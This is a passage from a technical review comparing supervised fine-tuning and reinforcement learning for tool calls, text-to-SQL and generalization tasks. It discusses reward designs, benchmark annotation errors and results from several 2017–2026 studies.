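| SFT on the same 14,000 | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |
| SFT on 50,000 others | 85.8% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
| SFT on those 50,000, then RL on 14,000 | 86.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |

RL raised schema validity by 13 points but field accuracy by only 1.5. Because the reward favoured content over form, this is better evidence than the recipe experiment that RL teaches form more easily than content.

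With the same examples, SFT did better on both measures. Feng and colleagues suspect that a 3B model is too weak to learn much from its own attempts, and learns more from the outputs of frontier models, which wrote the training references. If the model misreads a label in every rollout, it can learn the correct text from the reference but not from the reward. SFT may also have taught the model to phrase answers as frontier models do. That would help on the test, because frontier models also drafted the test references, and the scoring rejects some answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

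SFT also showed no clear plateau, even at 114,000 examples, so adding more demonstrations was still reasonable. The RL runs didn't train the model to reason first, and Feng and colleagues leave that and better rewards to future work.

### Scoring a tool call in parts

*ToolRL* is probably the best-known case for using RL on tool calls. *ToolRL* gives 1 point for the required output format and scores the calls as follows:

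```
correctness = 6 · (tool name + argument names + argument values) / maximum − 3
```

Suppose the reference calls find_first_train with an origin, a destination and a date. The model can earn at most 5 points: 1 for the tool's name, 1 for the full set of argument names, and 1 for each of the three values.

| Call | Tool name | Argument names | Values | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
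| Wrong date | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Cities swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| find_last_train with the right arguments | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

Choosing the wrong tool costs no more than getting the date wrong, which is the weakness that *MATCH* later addressed.

The researchers applied GRPO to 4,000 examples from three public datasets, without a warm start. The baselines were the untrained model, SFT on the same 4,000 examples, and SFT on 400 of them followed by GRPO. These are the overall scores on the Berkeley leaderboard:

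| Model | Untrained | SFT | Short SFT, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 44.1% |

GRPO alone clearly beat SFT on the Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. The largest gap was 22 points, for Qwen2.5-7B, but about a quarter of it arose because SFT made the model worse than it was before training. The same happened on API-Bank, where that model scored 62.5% untrained, 47.1% after SFT and 64.7% after GRPO. An SFT run that lowers scores this much is a poor measure of what SFT can achieve. The paper also lists identical leaderboard scores in six of seven columns for the 3B and 7B models after SFT on 400 examples, which looks like a copying error.

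The researchers also tested the models on tasks unlike the training data. Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO did best on calls in programming languages absent from training, and on recognising that none of the available tools fits. On the second task, it was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 75.1% after SFT. Given a web search tool and questions that require several facts, the same model answered 60.0% correctly after GRPO, 49.6% after SFT and 52.0% untrained. For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised accuracy on these questions by only 2.4 percentage points over the untrained model.

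Partial credit for tool calls affected the model's ability to decline unsuitable tools far more than its accuracy on standard calls. When the researchers gave credit only for an exact match of all calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B's overall score fell from 46.2% to 36.7%. Its accuracy on the leaderboard's standard test calls slipped only from 78.0% to 76.4%, but its accuracy at declining unsuitable tools dropped from 56.4% to 12.2%. The paper doesn't explain why a coarser reward for calls should make a model call tools when it shouldn't.

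### A stronger SFT baseline

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) compares the methods on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters. It uses three public datasets: xLAM, where every request needs at least one call and over half need several; ToolACE, where more than half need none; and Glaive, which is mostly conversations. Near-duplicates were removed before 1,000 test examples were set aside from each dataset.

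SFT used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The GRPO reward gives 0.2 for a readable format, 0.3 for the right tools and 0.5 for the right arguments, and subtracts 0.1 for each extra call. Unlike *ToolRL*, this reward compares arguments only between calls to the same tool. When the request needs no tool, declining earns 1 and any call earns 0. The combined method used half the examples for SFT and the other half for GRPO.

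The table averages the results for exact matches over the six models, for training and testing on the same dataset:

| Exact matches (%) | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 73.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Glaive | 44.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 44.3 |

SFT was best in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, even though the GRPO reward used the same scoring function as the test.

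GRPO did better than SFT that updated all the weights, but worse than SFT with LoRA. With Qwen3-4B on xLAM, GRPO scored 83.3%, compared with 80.4% for full-weight SFT and 88.0% for LoRA. The order was the same on the other two datasets, so comparing GRPO only with full-weight SFT would have made RL look better than SFT.

GRPO did better than SFT on datasets the models hadn't trained on. Laskar and colleagues report that GRPO had the best score in 29 of 54 such tests, with an average lead over SFT of less than one point. However, 18 of the 54 used models trained on a mixture of all three datasets, so they hardly test transfer. In the other 36, GRPO beat SFT 26 times, by 1.4 points on average.

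That average combines very large differences in both directions. After training on Glaive, the 0.6B model scored 45.5% on xLAM with SFT and 70.9% with GRPO. No example in Glaive requires several calls at once, and a model that always writes a single call can score at most 46% on xLAM, so SFT probably taught the 0.6B model to do that. But after training on ToolACE, the 4B model scored 75.5% on xLAM with SFT and only 41.4% with GRPO. RL therefore doesn't reliably keep a model from learning the quirks of its training set.

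*STAR* (2026) found a similar weakness in SFT. On the Berkeley leaderboard, SFT lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score from 47.3% to 44.6%. The fine-tuned model did far worse on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, because it had learned to write calls in JSON and ACEBench requires Python syntax. Training with RL and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's token probabilities, produced a model that could handle the new syntax. Distillation alone had already reached 49.5% on the Berkeley leaderboard, so the improvement wasn't all due to RL.

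Tool use over several rounds of conversation is harder for RL to learn from scratch. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) trained models on 300 such tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. RL alone was unstable and brought limited gains, while SFT before RL improved both stability and performance. The untrained models in *ToolRL* solved at most 4.3% of the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, so RL starting from those models would rarely have a success to reinforce.

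### What is left after constrained decoding

Much of what RL improved in these studies is form, which constrained decoding can enforce without training. Hu and Wu compared the two directly, using a constrained-decoding program called Outlines:

| Qwen3-4B on recipes | Parses | Structure correct | Content score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 100% | 99.8% | 79.5% | 15 |
| RL | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% | 91 |

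Outlines did better than RL on the output's form but worse on its content. Hu and Wu suggest combining them but didn't test this. A test would show whether RL still does better on content when the form is guaranteed.

They also cite speed as a reason to prefer RL, but this argument has weakened. Chavan found that Outlines slowed most models by 9% to 13% once it had processed the schema, and that XGrammar, a newer program, usually slowed them by less than 4%. Constraints also corrected some values. Two small models wrote prices as text ("4.98" instead of 4.98), and forcing them to write numbers made every value on that task correct.

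Constraints reduce accuracy when they interfere with the model's choice of content. Feng and colleagues tested six OpenAI and Google models with and without the companies' structured-output modes. Turning the mode on lowered the share of correct fields by 1.7 to 5.1 points in all six. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of this loss may be avoidable. When Nguyen and colleagues let six Qwen models reason freely and constrained only the final JSON, accuracy on a letter puzzle rose by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

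Ahn and colleagues compared constrained decoding with SFT on JSON extraction. With Qwen3-4B, XGrammar raised schema validity by 3.1 points but lowered exact matches by 4.1. SFT on their own data, in which a program had checked every value against a spreadsheet, raised validity by 7.1 points and exact matches by 36.2. These gains depended on the data, since SFT on three other datasets made the model worse on all measures. They didn't try RL, but gains of this size suggest that a developer should improve the reference outputs used for SFT before adding RL.

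The best remaining reason to use RL is for content that a program can check but a grammar can't supply. In SchemaBench's custom tasks, a grammar can require a field to contain base64 characters, but the model still has to encode the right phrase. RL's lead over SFT was largest on these tasks, at 32 points for the 8B model and 21 for the 3B model.

A grammar can guarantee that a tool call is valid, but not that the user needs one. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) started from a small model that already got 95.5% of simple calls on the Berkeley leaderboard right. Most of the paper's SFT recipes made the model worse on average, partly because the fine-tuned model called the tool closest to the topic even when no tool fitted the request. Supervised examples of such requests raised its accuracy on them from 75.0% to 89.6%, about where it had been before fine-tuning.

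## What has running the query done for models that write SQL?

A text-to-SQL model turns a question in plain English into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Running the query is a good way to check it, because many differently written queries return the same table. An execution reward compares the results of running the model's query and the reference query on the same database.

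Suppose a railway keeps its bookings in this table, and a user asks how many passengers have booked first class to Turin:

| passenger | class | destination |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | first | Turin |
| Ben | second | Turin |
| Cleo | first | Turin |
| Ana | first | Milan |

```sql
-- A (the reference)
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT passenger) FROM bookings WHERE class = 'first' AND destination = 'Turin'
-- B
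SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT passenger) FROM bookings WHERE destination = 'Turin' AND class = 'first'
-- C
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM bookings WHERE class = 'first' AND destination = 'Turin'
```

B lists the conditions in a different order and returns the same number as A on any database. The SFT loss penalizes it, but an execution reward gives it full credit. C counts bookings instead of passengers. It gets full credit because it also returns 2 here, but it would return 3 if Ana booked a second first-class trip to Turin.

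An execution reward gives no partial credit. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query that scores zero because it looks for "Female" in a database that stores "F".

### A small gain from RL in 2017

In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) used an execution reward on WikiSQL, their dataset of 80,654 questions about Wikipedia tables. Each WikiSQL query reads one table and returns one column, or a summary of it such as a count, for the rows that meet some conditions. Zhong and colleagues first trained a small network on the reference queries, then used RL for the part that writes the conditions. The reward was 1 for the right result, −1 for a valid query with the wrong result, and −2 for an invalid query.

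| Model | Right result | Exact match with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier general-purpose network | 35.9% | 23.4% |
| Network that can only copy words from the question, column names and SQL keywords | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Separate components for each part of the query | 57.1% | 47.4% |
| The same, with RL | 59.4% | 48.3% |

RL accounts for 2.3 of the 23.5 points gained, and the design of the network accounts for the rest. Zhong and colleagues introduced RL because the order of a query's conditions doesn't matter. That can't directly explain much of RL's gain, since a supervised model that writes the conditions in a different order already gets credit for the right result. In the cases where only the RL model was right, the supervised model had usually written a wrong condition.

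Xu, Liu and Song (2017), in *SQLNet*, did better without RL by filling the slots of a fixed sketch:

```
SELECT $AGG $COLUMN WHERE $COLUMN $OP $VALUE (AND $COLUMN $OP $VALUE)*
```

For each column in the table, their network estimates the probability that the query's conditions use it. It also predicts how many conditions there are, takes that many of the most probable columns, and then chooses an operator and a value for each. Because the network predicts a set of columns instead of a sequence, the loss can't penalize a different order.

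SQLNet returned the right result for 68.0% of the test questions. On the conditions alone, the researchers' own copy of Seq2SQL was right 60.2% of the time, or 61.2% ignoring their order. Predicting a set raised accuracy on the conditions from 61.2% to 67.1%, and two other changes to the network raised it to 71.9%. The better output design therefore added about six points to accuracy on the conditions, while RL had added 2.3 points to the share of right results.

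This worked because every WikiSQL query fits the sketch. Queries on real databases often combine several tables or contain other queries, so recent systems have a language model write the whole query.

### RL with language models

Most recent work uses BIRD, a benchmark with larger databases and harder questions. It has 9,428 training questions and 1,534 development questions, many with a hint about what the data means. A model's score is the share of its queries that return the same result as the reference query.

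Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO and a reward made up of six parts:

- 3 for the right result
- up to 2 from a judge model that compares a wrong query with the reference
- 1 for a query that runs without an error
- up to 1 for using the same tables and columns as the reference
- up to 1 for sharing pairs of neighbouring words with the reference
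- 1 for writing the reasoning and the answer in the required format

They used 8,026 of the BIRD training questions, after removing those that both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had flagged as incorrect. Another model first narrowed each database down to the relevant tables and columns. The 7B model scored as follows on the development questions:

| Training | Right result |
|---|---|
| None | 58.7% |
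| SFT on the reference queries | 61.5% |
| SFT on reasoning and queries | 62.8% |
| RL with the execution reward | 62.3% |
| RL with all rewards, without reasoning | 62.3% |
| RL with all rewards | 64.0% |

The full method beat SFT on the reference queries by 2.5 points and SFT with reasoning by only 1.2 points, or 18 questions. RL with the execution reward alone did slightly worse than SFT with reasoning.

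RL had a clearer advantage on Spider, an older benchmark with different databases. The released 7B model scored 77.9%. SFT on BIRD's reference queries lowered its score to 68.1%, while RL raised it to 78.7%. On a version of Spider that replaces words in the questions with synonyms, the released model scored 66.2%, the SFT model 51.9% and the RL model 69.3%. RL's main benefit on Spider was therefore that it preserved what the model could already do. The researchers don't report these tests for SFT with reasoning, so some of the drop after SFT may come from training the model to answer without reasoning.

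Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, chose a much simpler reward: 1 for the right result, 0.1 for any other query that runs, and 0 otherwise. Their best models started from OmniSQL, a family of models that another team had fine-tuned on about 2.5 million synthetic examples as well as the BIRD and Spider training sets. They then used about 28,000 questions for RL, of which 8,017 came from BIRD. The 7B models scored as follows on BIRD's development questions:

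| Training | Right result |
|---|---|
| None | 50.9% |
| SFT (OmniSQL) | 63.9% |
| RL on BIRD alone | 63.9% |
| SFT, then RL on BIRD alone | 67.6% |
| SFT, then RL on all 28,000 questions | 68.9% |

RL on about 8,000 questions matched SFT on more than 2.5 million examples, and combining the two added almost four points. But most of the SFT examples were synthetic, and the comparison doesn't include SFT on the same 8,000 questions.

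RL raised the 32B model's score from 64.5% to 70.5%, and the model scored 71.8% on BIRD's hidden test set. The prompt mattered too, since RL with a different prompt reached only 67.9%. SFT seems to have prepared the 32B model for RL without raising its score beforehand. The released Qwen model also scored 64.5%, but RL from that model reached 66.6%, slightly less than the 67.9% from OmniSQL.

A large SFT stage before RL doesn't always help. Yao and colleagues cite results from *SQL-R1*, another RL system, in which SFT on 200,000 examples before RL lowered the BIRD score from 63.1% to 59.2%. Starting RL from OmniSQL instead raised the score to 66.6%.

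### Do partial rewards help or distract?

*Progress-SQL* (2026) describes the execution reward as highly sparse, which is the usual argument for partial credit. In Pourreza and colleagues' experiments, each additional reward raised the score slightly, for a total gain of 1.7 points. Yao and colleagues found that finer rewards made models "lazy", meaning that the models earned easy partial credit instead of writing correct queries. They give no figures.

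Their direct comparison with *Reasoning-SQL* overstates their lead. Their 14B model, trained on BIRD alone, scored 66.5%, which is 1.2 points above the 65.3% scored by the trained 14B model in *Reasoning-SQL*. They compare it instead with a 64.2% result, which Pourreza and colleagues got by giving the released model examples of good reasoning without training it. On Spider, the simple reward appears to lead by 5.8 points, but the two papers measured the same untrained model at 86.6% and 79.4%, so most of that lead existed before training.

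Partial credit can be based on either the text of the queries or their results. Comparing the text brings back the problem of valid alternatives. If the three booking queries are split at spaces, B shares 9 of 15 distinct word pairs with the reference and scores 0.60, while C, which is right only by luck, shares 9 of 14 and scores 0.64. The reward for using the same columns corrects this ranking, because C never mentions the passenger column.

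Pourreza and colleagues say they chose the weights so that no wrong query can score higher than a correct one. That is true only if correct queries automatically get the judge's 2 points. Otherwise, a wrong query that closely resembles the reference could earn almost 6, while a correct one written very differently might earn little more than 5.

*Think2SQL* (2025) instead gives partial credit for the results, based on how much of the returned table is right, how much of the correct table it covers, and whether it has the right size. A 3B model trained with this reward scored 50.0% on BIRD, compared with 48.5% with the execution reward and 46.0% after SFT with reasoning. When SFT came before RL, the model scored 48.2% with either reward. A later version of *Think2SQL*, which uses Qwen3 models, reports that a denser reward based on execution did significantly better than a pass-or-fail one.

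Partial rewards probably help a little, especially those that compare query results. But the differences are mostly one or two points, and with 1,534 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples is about 1.7 points. The execution reward is less sparse here than in the planning experiments because the released 7B model already answers more than half of the questions correctly.

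### Wrong reference queries

Errors in the benchmarks are a bigger problem than the choice of reward. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development questions, and in 62.8% of the examples checked in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark. Correcting the errors changed systems' scores by −7% to +31% and their rankings by up to nine places.

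The training data is no better. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had SQL experts check about 2,500 random examples from BIRD's training set. They corrected 52% of the reference queries, 26% of the questions and 18% of the hints. One question asks about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query selects those with more than 10. Other queries return only one of several tied winners, or count the same person twice, as C can.

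The filters used in 2025 can't have caught most of these errors. *Reasoning-SQL* and *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* each removed about 1,400 of BIRD's 9,428 training examples. Even if all the removed examples had wrong queries, more than 40% of the remaining queries would be wrong. Asking a model to find the errors isn't enough, since the o3-based reviewer that Zhu, Choi and colleagues used found only about a quarter of them.

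Wrong references should affect SFT and RL differently. SFT trains the model to copy every wrong query, however strange the mistake. RL reinforces the mistake only when a rollout returns the same wrong result. Otherwise, every rollout fails and GRPO learns nothing from the example. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are correct and one repeats the annotator's mistake. The wrong query gets an advantage of 3.87, and each correct query gets −0.26. RL should therefore strongly reinforce plausible mistakes, such as leaving out DISTINCT, but not odd ones that the model never makes.

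Zhu, Choi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that this matters. They trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, with RL on either the original BIRD training set or their corrected examples, then tested it on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. The table works back from the gains and final scores that they report:

| Training | Only reference queries corrected | Questions and hints corrected too |
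|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| RL on the original data | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| RL on the corrected data | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| RL on the corrected data, with an improved reward | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Training on the original data made the model worse, even though that run had almost four times as much data and also used the improved reward. In a related experiment, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, a post about the same work, adds that changes to the algorithm couldn't make up for wrong labels.

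Some of the gain may come from learning the correctors' conventions, because members of the same team also worked on the corrected tests. But that probably isn't the whole explanation. When the team trained Qwen3-235B on the corrected data instead of the original data, it scored 12 and 14 points higher on two versions of Spider 2.0, a benchmark that other researchers wrote.

These results also cast doubt on the earlier comparisons. BIRD's training and development questions contain similar annotation mistakes, so a model trained with either SFT or RL can raise its score on the uncorrected benchmark by learning to repeat them. This could easily account for differences of one or two points.

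### How often queries are right by luck

Even when the reference query is correct, a wrong query can return the same result by accident. Zhu, Choi and colleagues used VeriEQL to check the queries that had earned a reward. The program looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. On average, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference, and the share didn't fall over 300 training steps. In one case, the reference averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

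The model still loses reward for such mistakes if they make the query fail on other databases. Nair and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of GRPO in which a model starts out making errors in 20% of its joins, the parts of a query that combine tables. When these errors never changed the result, the error rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps. When 30% of them changed the result, it fell to 5.4% within 500 steps. The simulation adjusts only two error probabilities, so it doesn't predict how fast a real model would learn.

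The improved reward in the table lowers the score from 1 to 0.8 when VeriEQL finds a difference, rather than to 0, because VeriEQL can be wrong. In a group with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, the lucky query still gets an advantage of 0.77, so training still reinforces it. The lower score discourages lucky queries mainly in groups where most of the other queries are fully correct.

The improved reward also subtracts 0.1 if the model doesn't list what each hint requires or doesn't check its query against the hints before answering. The model had ignored one hint that defined sodium-free recipes as those with zero sodium, and used a limit of 5 instead. In a pilot test, ignored hints caused 8 of 33 failures before this change and 1 of 23 after it. Together, the two changes added 2.8 and 3.8 points, much less than the corrected data did.

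### Scores in 2026

By June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 led the BIRD leaderboard with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. Much smaller models trained with RL can match these general-purpose models. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained the 31B version of Gemma 4 to run draft queries and repair them before answering. The trained model scored 73.66% on the development questions.

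BIRD lists human performance as 92.96%, measured with data engineers and database students. Zhu, Choi and colleagues describe their model as the first to reach human level, but its scores come from corrected development questions, not the BIRD test set used for the human score.

Scores on the original benchmark are also hard to interpret. In Mini-Dev, 16% of the reference queries are wrong even if the questions and hints are accepted as written. If all of these queries return wrong results, a perfect model would score only about 84%. The people tested scored higher, perhaps because the test set has fewer errors or because they made the same assumptions as the annotators.

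Zhu, Choi and colleagues found that in 69% of their model's remaining failures on the corrected questions, it had chosen a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question, but not the one used in the reference. In most of the other failures, the model left out a condition that the database required, such as excluding missing values.

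## Would supervised training do as well on the same data?

Most of the comparisons so far gave RL something that SFT didn't get. In the chart study it was cleaner examples, and in *CARL* it was hundreds of attempts at each problem. Other experiments, mostly on puzzles and mathematics, were designed to remove this advantage. They suggest that SFT can match RL if its data has varied prompts, visible reasoning and enough different outputs. However, the best of those outputs came from models already trained with RL.

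### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) bases the claim in its title on two tasks whose rules are easy to change. In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each number once and equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows written directions through city streets and chooses a move at each step.

During training on the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave the new values. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king, the old rule allows 3 × (10 − 4 + 2) = 24. Under the new rule, the same formula gives 33, and a correct answer is 13 + 2 × 4 + 3. For navigation, the model trained with compass directions such as "north", and the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". Chu and colleagues also changed the pictures, from black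 suits to red ones in the card game and from New York to other cities in navigation.

They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B a first round of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation.

| Test | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
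| Navigation from text, relative directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from pictures, relative directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as pictures, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from pictures, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The two rows with relative directions give accuracy per step.)

More SFT made the model worse in every row, while RL made it better. But RL gained only three or four points on the card game with new values, and gains there depended on letting the model retry after the verifier returned a message about its error. In a separate comparison, RL gained 0.5 points on the new rule when the model had one attempt and 6.0 points when it had up to ten.

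RL still needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the verifier couldn't score. But when RL started from an overtrained SFT checkpoint, the model kept applying the old rule when given a new one. RL on the old rule never rewards a model for following a new one, so it may preserve the ability to follow instructions but not restore it once lost.

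### How much of the failure comes from fixed prompts?

A score of 1.3% on navigation is suspiciously low, since random choices among the allowed moves should do better. The model may have kept answering with compass directions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of explanation on GeneralPoints, with answers in JSON, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

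The researchers' Sokoban training prompts always used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the four moves. After SFT on 3,981 expert moves, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves to numbers, letters or symbols. The researchers then ran a test in which the prompt specified numbers but the scorer accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it had learned to play the game but also to ignore the move names in the prompt, which had never changed during training.

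Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the SFT data. They varied the prompts, using random words for the moves in each Sokoban example and several sets of values for the face cards. They also added written reasoning before each answer. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, where the Sokoban column for renamed moves averages three ways of renaming them:

| Training (success in %) | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
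|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed prompts | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 88 | 9 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT on reasoning, fixed prompts | 58 | 28 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 98 | 40 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after a short warm start | 67 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

With both changes, SFT beat RL in every column. The same was true of Llama-3.1-8B, except that RL did better with five cards (37% against 23%).

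Fixed prompts explain the Sokoban failure well, but they explain less of Chu and colleagues' card result. Varied prompts alone added one point under their rule, which makes face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. That test changes the arithmetic as well as the instructions, because the training data contained no numbers above 10. Most of the improvement on it came from adding reasoning.

The comparison also favours SFT in some ways. The reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that Lin and colleagues had trained with RL on the same tasks, and they discarded its wrong answers. The table has no RL run with varied prompts. In Sokoban, the reward was 1 for the expert's move and at most 0.1 for any other, so RL couldn't learn from a different solution that worked. The experiment shows that better data can fix SFT's failures on new instructions, but RL helped produce that data.

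### One solution per problem or eight

SFT usually trains on one solution to each problem, while RL trains on several. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts for each. Of the 138,264 rollouts, 39,623 were correct. They then tested the model on mathematics and on 12 benchmarks from other areas, including science, Chinese exams and action planning.

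RL raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other benchmarks, which measures transfer, from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 solutions to each problem and kept one correct solution if they found any. That was enough to roughly match RL in mathematics, but not in transfer:

| Training | Outputs used | Transfer average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
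| RL | 138,264 | 43.8 |
| SFT, one solution per problem from a larger model | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one solution per problem from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, as many outputs as RL, from the larger model | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, as many outputs as RL, from the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, as many outputs as RL, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger one | 138,264 | 44.4 |

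When SFT used as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, its transfer average came close to RL's. The gap closed when the size of SFT's training set matched RL's total number of rollouts, including the wrong ones. The extra computation wasn't the main reason, because three epochs on the 39,623 correct solutions took almost as much computation as one pass over the full set but transferred less well.

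The mixture's 0.6-point lead over RL is too small to show that SFT is better. It is about one standard error of the difference, and each score comes from a single training run. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

The source of the solutions made a much larger difference. Even with 138,264 outputs, SFT on the larger model's solutions scored 36.7, seven points below SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions. A developer copying the better-scoring method would therefore have to run RL first. The study doesn't test solutions sampled from the model before RL, which would show whether RL is needed at all. In Chaudhry's smaller experiment on counting problems, SFT on solutions sampled before RL brought no gain.

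Much of the measured transfer may also reflect output format. With one solution per problem, SFT on the RL-trained model's outputs scored 5.1 points lower than RL, and almost three quarters of that gap came from two tests, the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. On MMLU-Pro, RL scored 45.7% and SFT on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing should score about 10%, because each question has up to ten options, so the scorer probably couldn't find an answer in most of that SFT model's outputs.

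SFT was already ahead of RL on the planning questions. The untrained model scored 23.3, the RL-trained model scored 50.1, and SFT on one solution per problem from the RL-trained model scored 58.0. These questions test reasoning about actions and don't ask for a complete plan, so the results are only indirect evidence about structured outputs.

### Why copying wrong solutions can help

About 71% of the outputs in the full SFT set have wrong final answers. Hou and colleagues think these outputs help because most of the reasoning in them is sound. They asked two language models to judge samples of 10,000 wrong solutions, and the models rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones, the transfer average barely changed, from 43.7 to 43.4.

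This may not carry over to plans or JSON. A wrong mathematics solution can contain a page of useful reasoning before the mistake, but a tool call with a missing bracket gives the model a broken format to copy. Developers who try this with structured outputs should probably discard at least the rollouts that break the schema.

Larger sets also contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138 in all. The set with one solution per problem included 101 of them, and the set with eight per problem included 132. When they removed solutions that used the rarer methods, the fine-tuned model used those methods less on MMLU-Pro, and its correct answers using them fell from 108 to 40. The comparison doesn't show how much overall accuracy changed.

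They also prove, for a one-layer transformer, that SFT generalizes to methods that are common enough in its data and fails on rare ones, while RL learns all correct answers equally. The RL result assumes a single update from a starting point that treats all correct answers alike. The update uses the exact average reward, so the result leaves out the sampling that causes diversity collapse.

### When SFT forgets

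In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems with SFT and with RL. The two models scored similarly on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, at 69.2% for SFT and 71.4% for RL. RL did much better on CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions. SFT lowered the score from 77.6% to 30.1%, while the RL model scored 76.1%.

Shi and colleagues compared the models' internal activations and found that SFT quickly added many specialized features, while RL changed the model more gradually and kept most of its existing features. One would expect this difference if RL trains on text to which the model already assigns high probability.

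The forgetting is a serious drawback, but the two models learned from different solutions, because an RL model generates its own. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the SFT model might have forgotten less if it had been trained on more solutions, generated by a model more similar to it.

### Methods between SFT and RL

SFT and RL differ in who writes the training outputs, what judges them, and how detailed the feedback is. Several methods change only some of these:

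| Method | Who writes the outputs | What judges them | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | Nothing during training | Every token |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Usually the model itself | A verifier | Keep or discard |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | A teacher model | Every token |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | The model, one step at a time | Similarity to an expert's step | Every step |
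| GRPO | The model itself | Any reward | The whole output |

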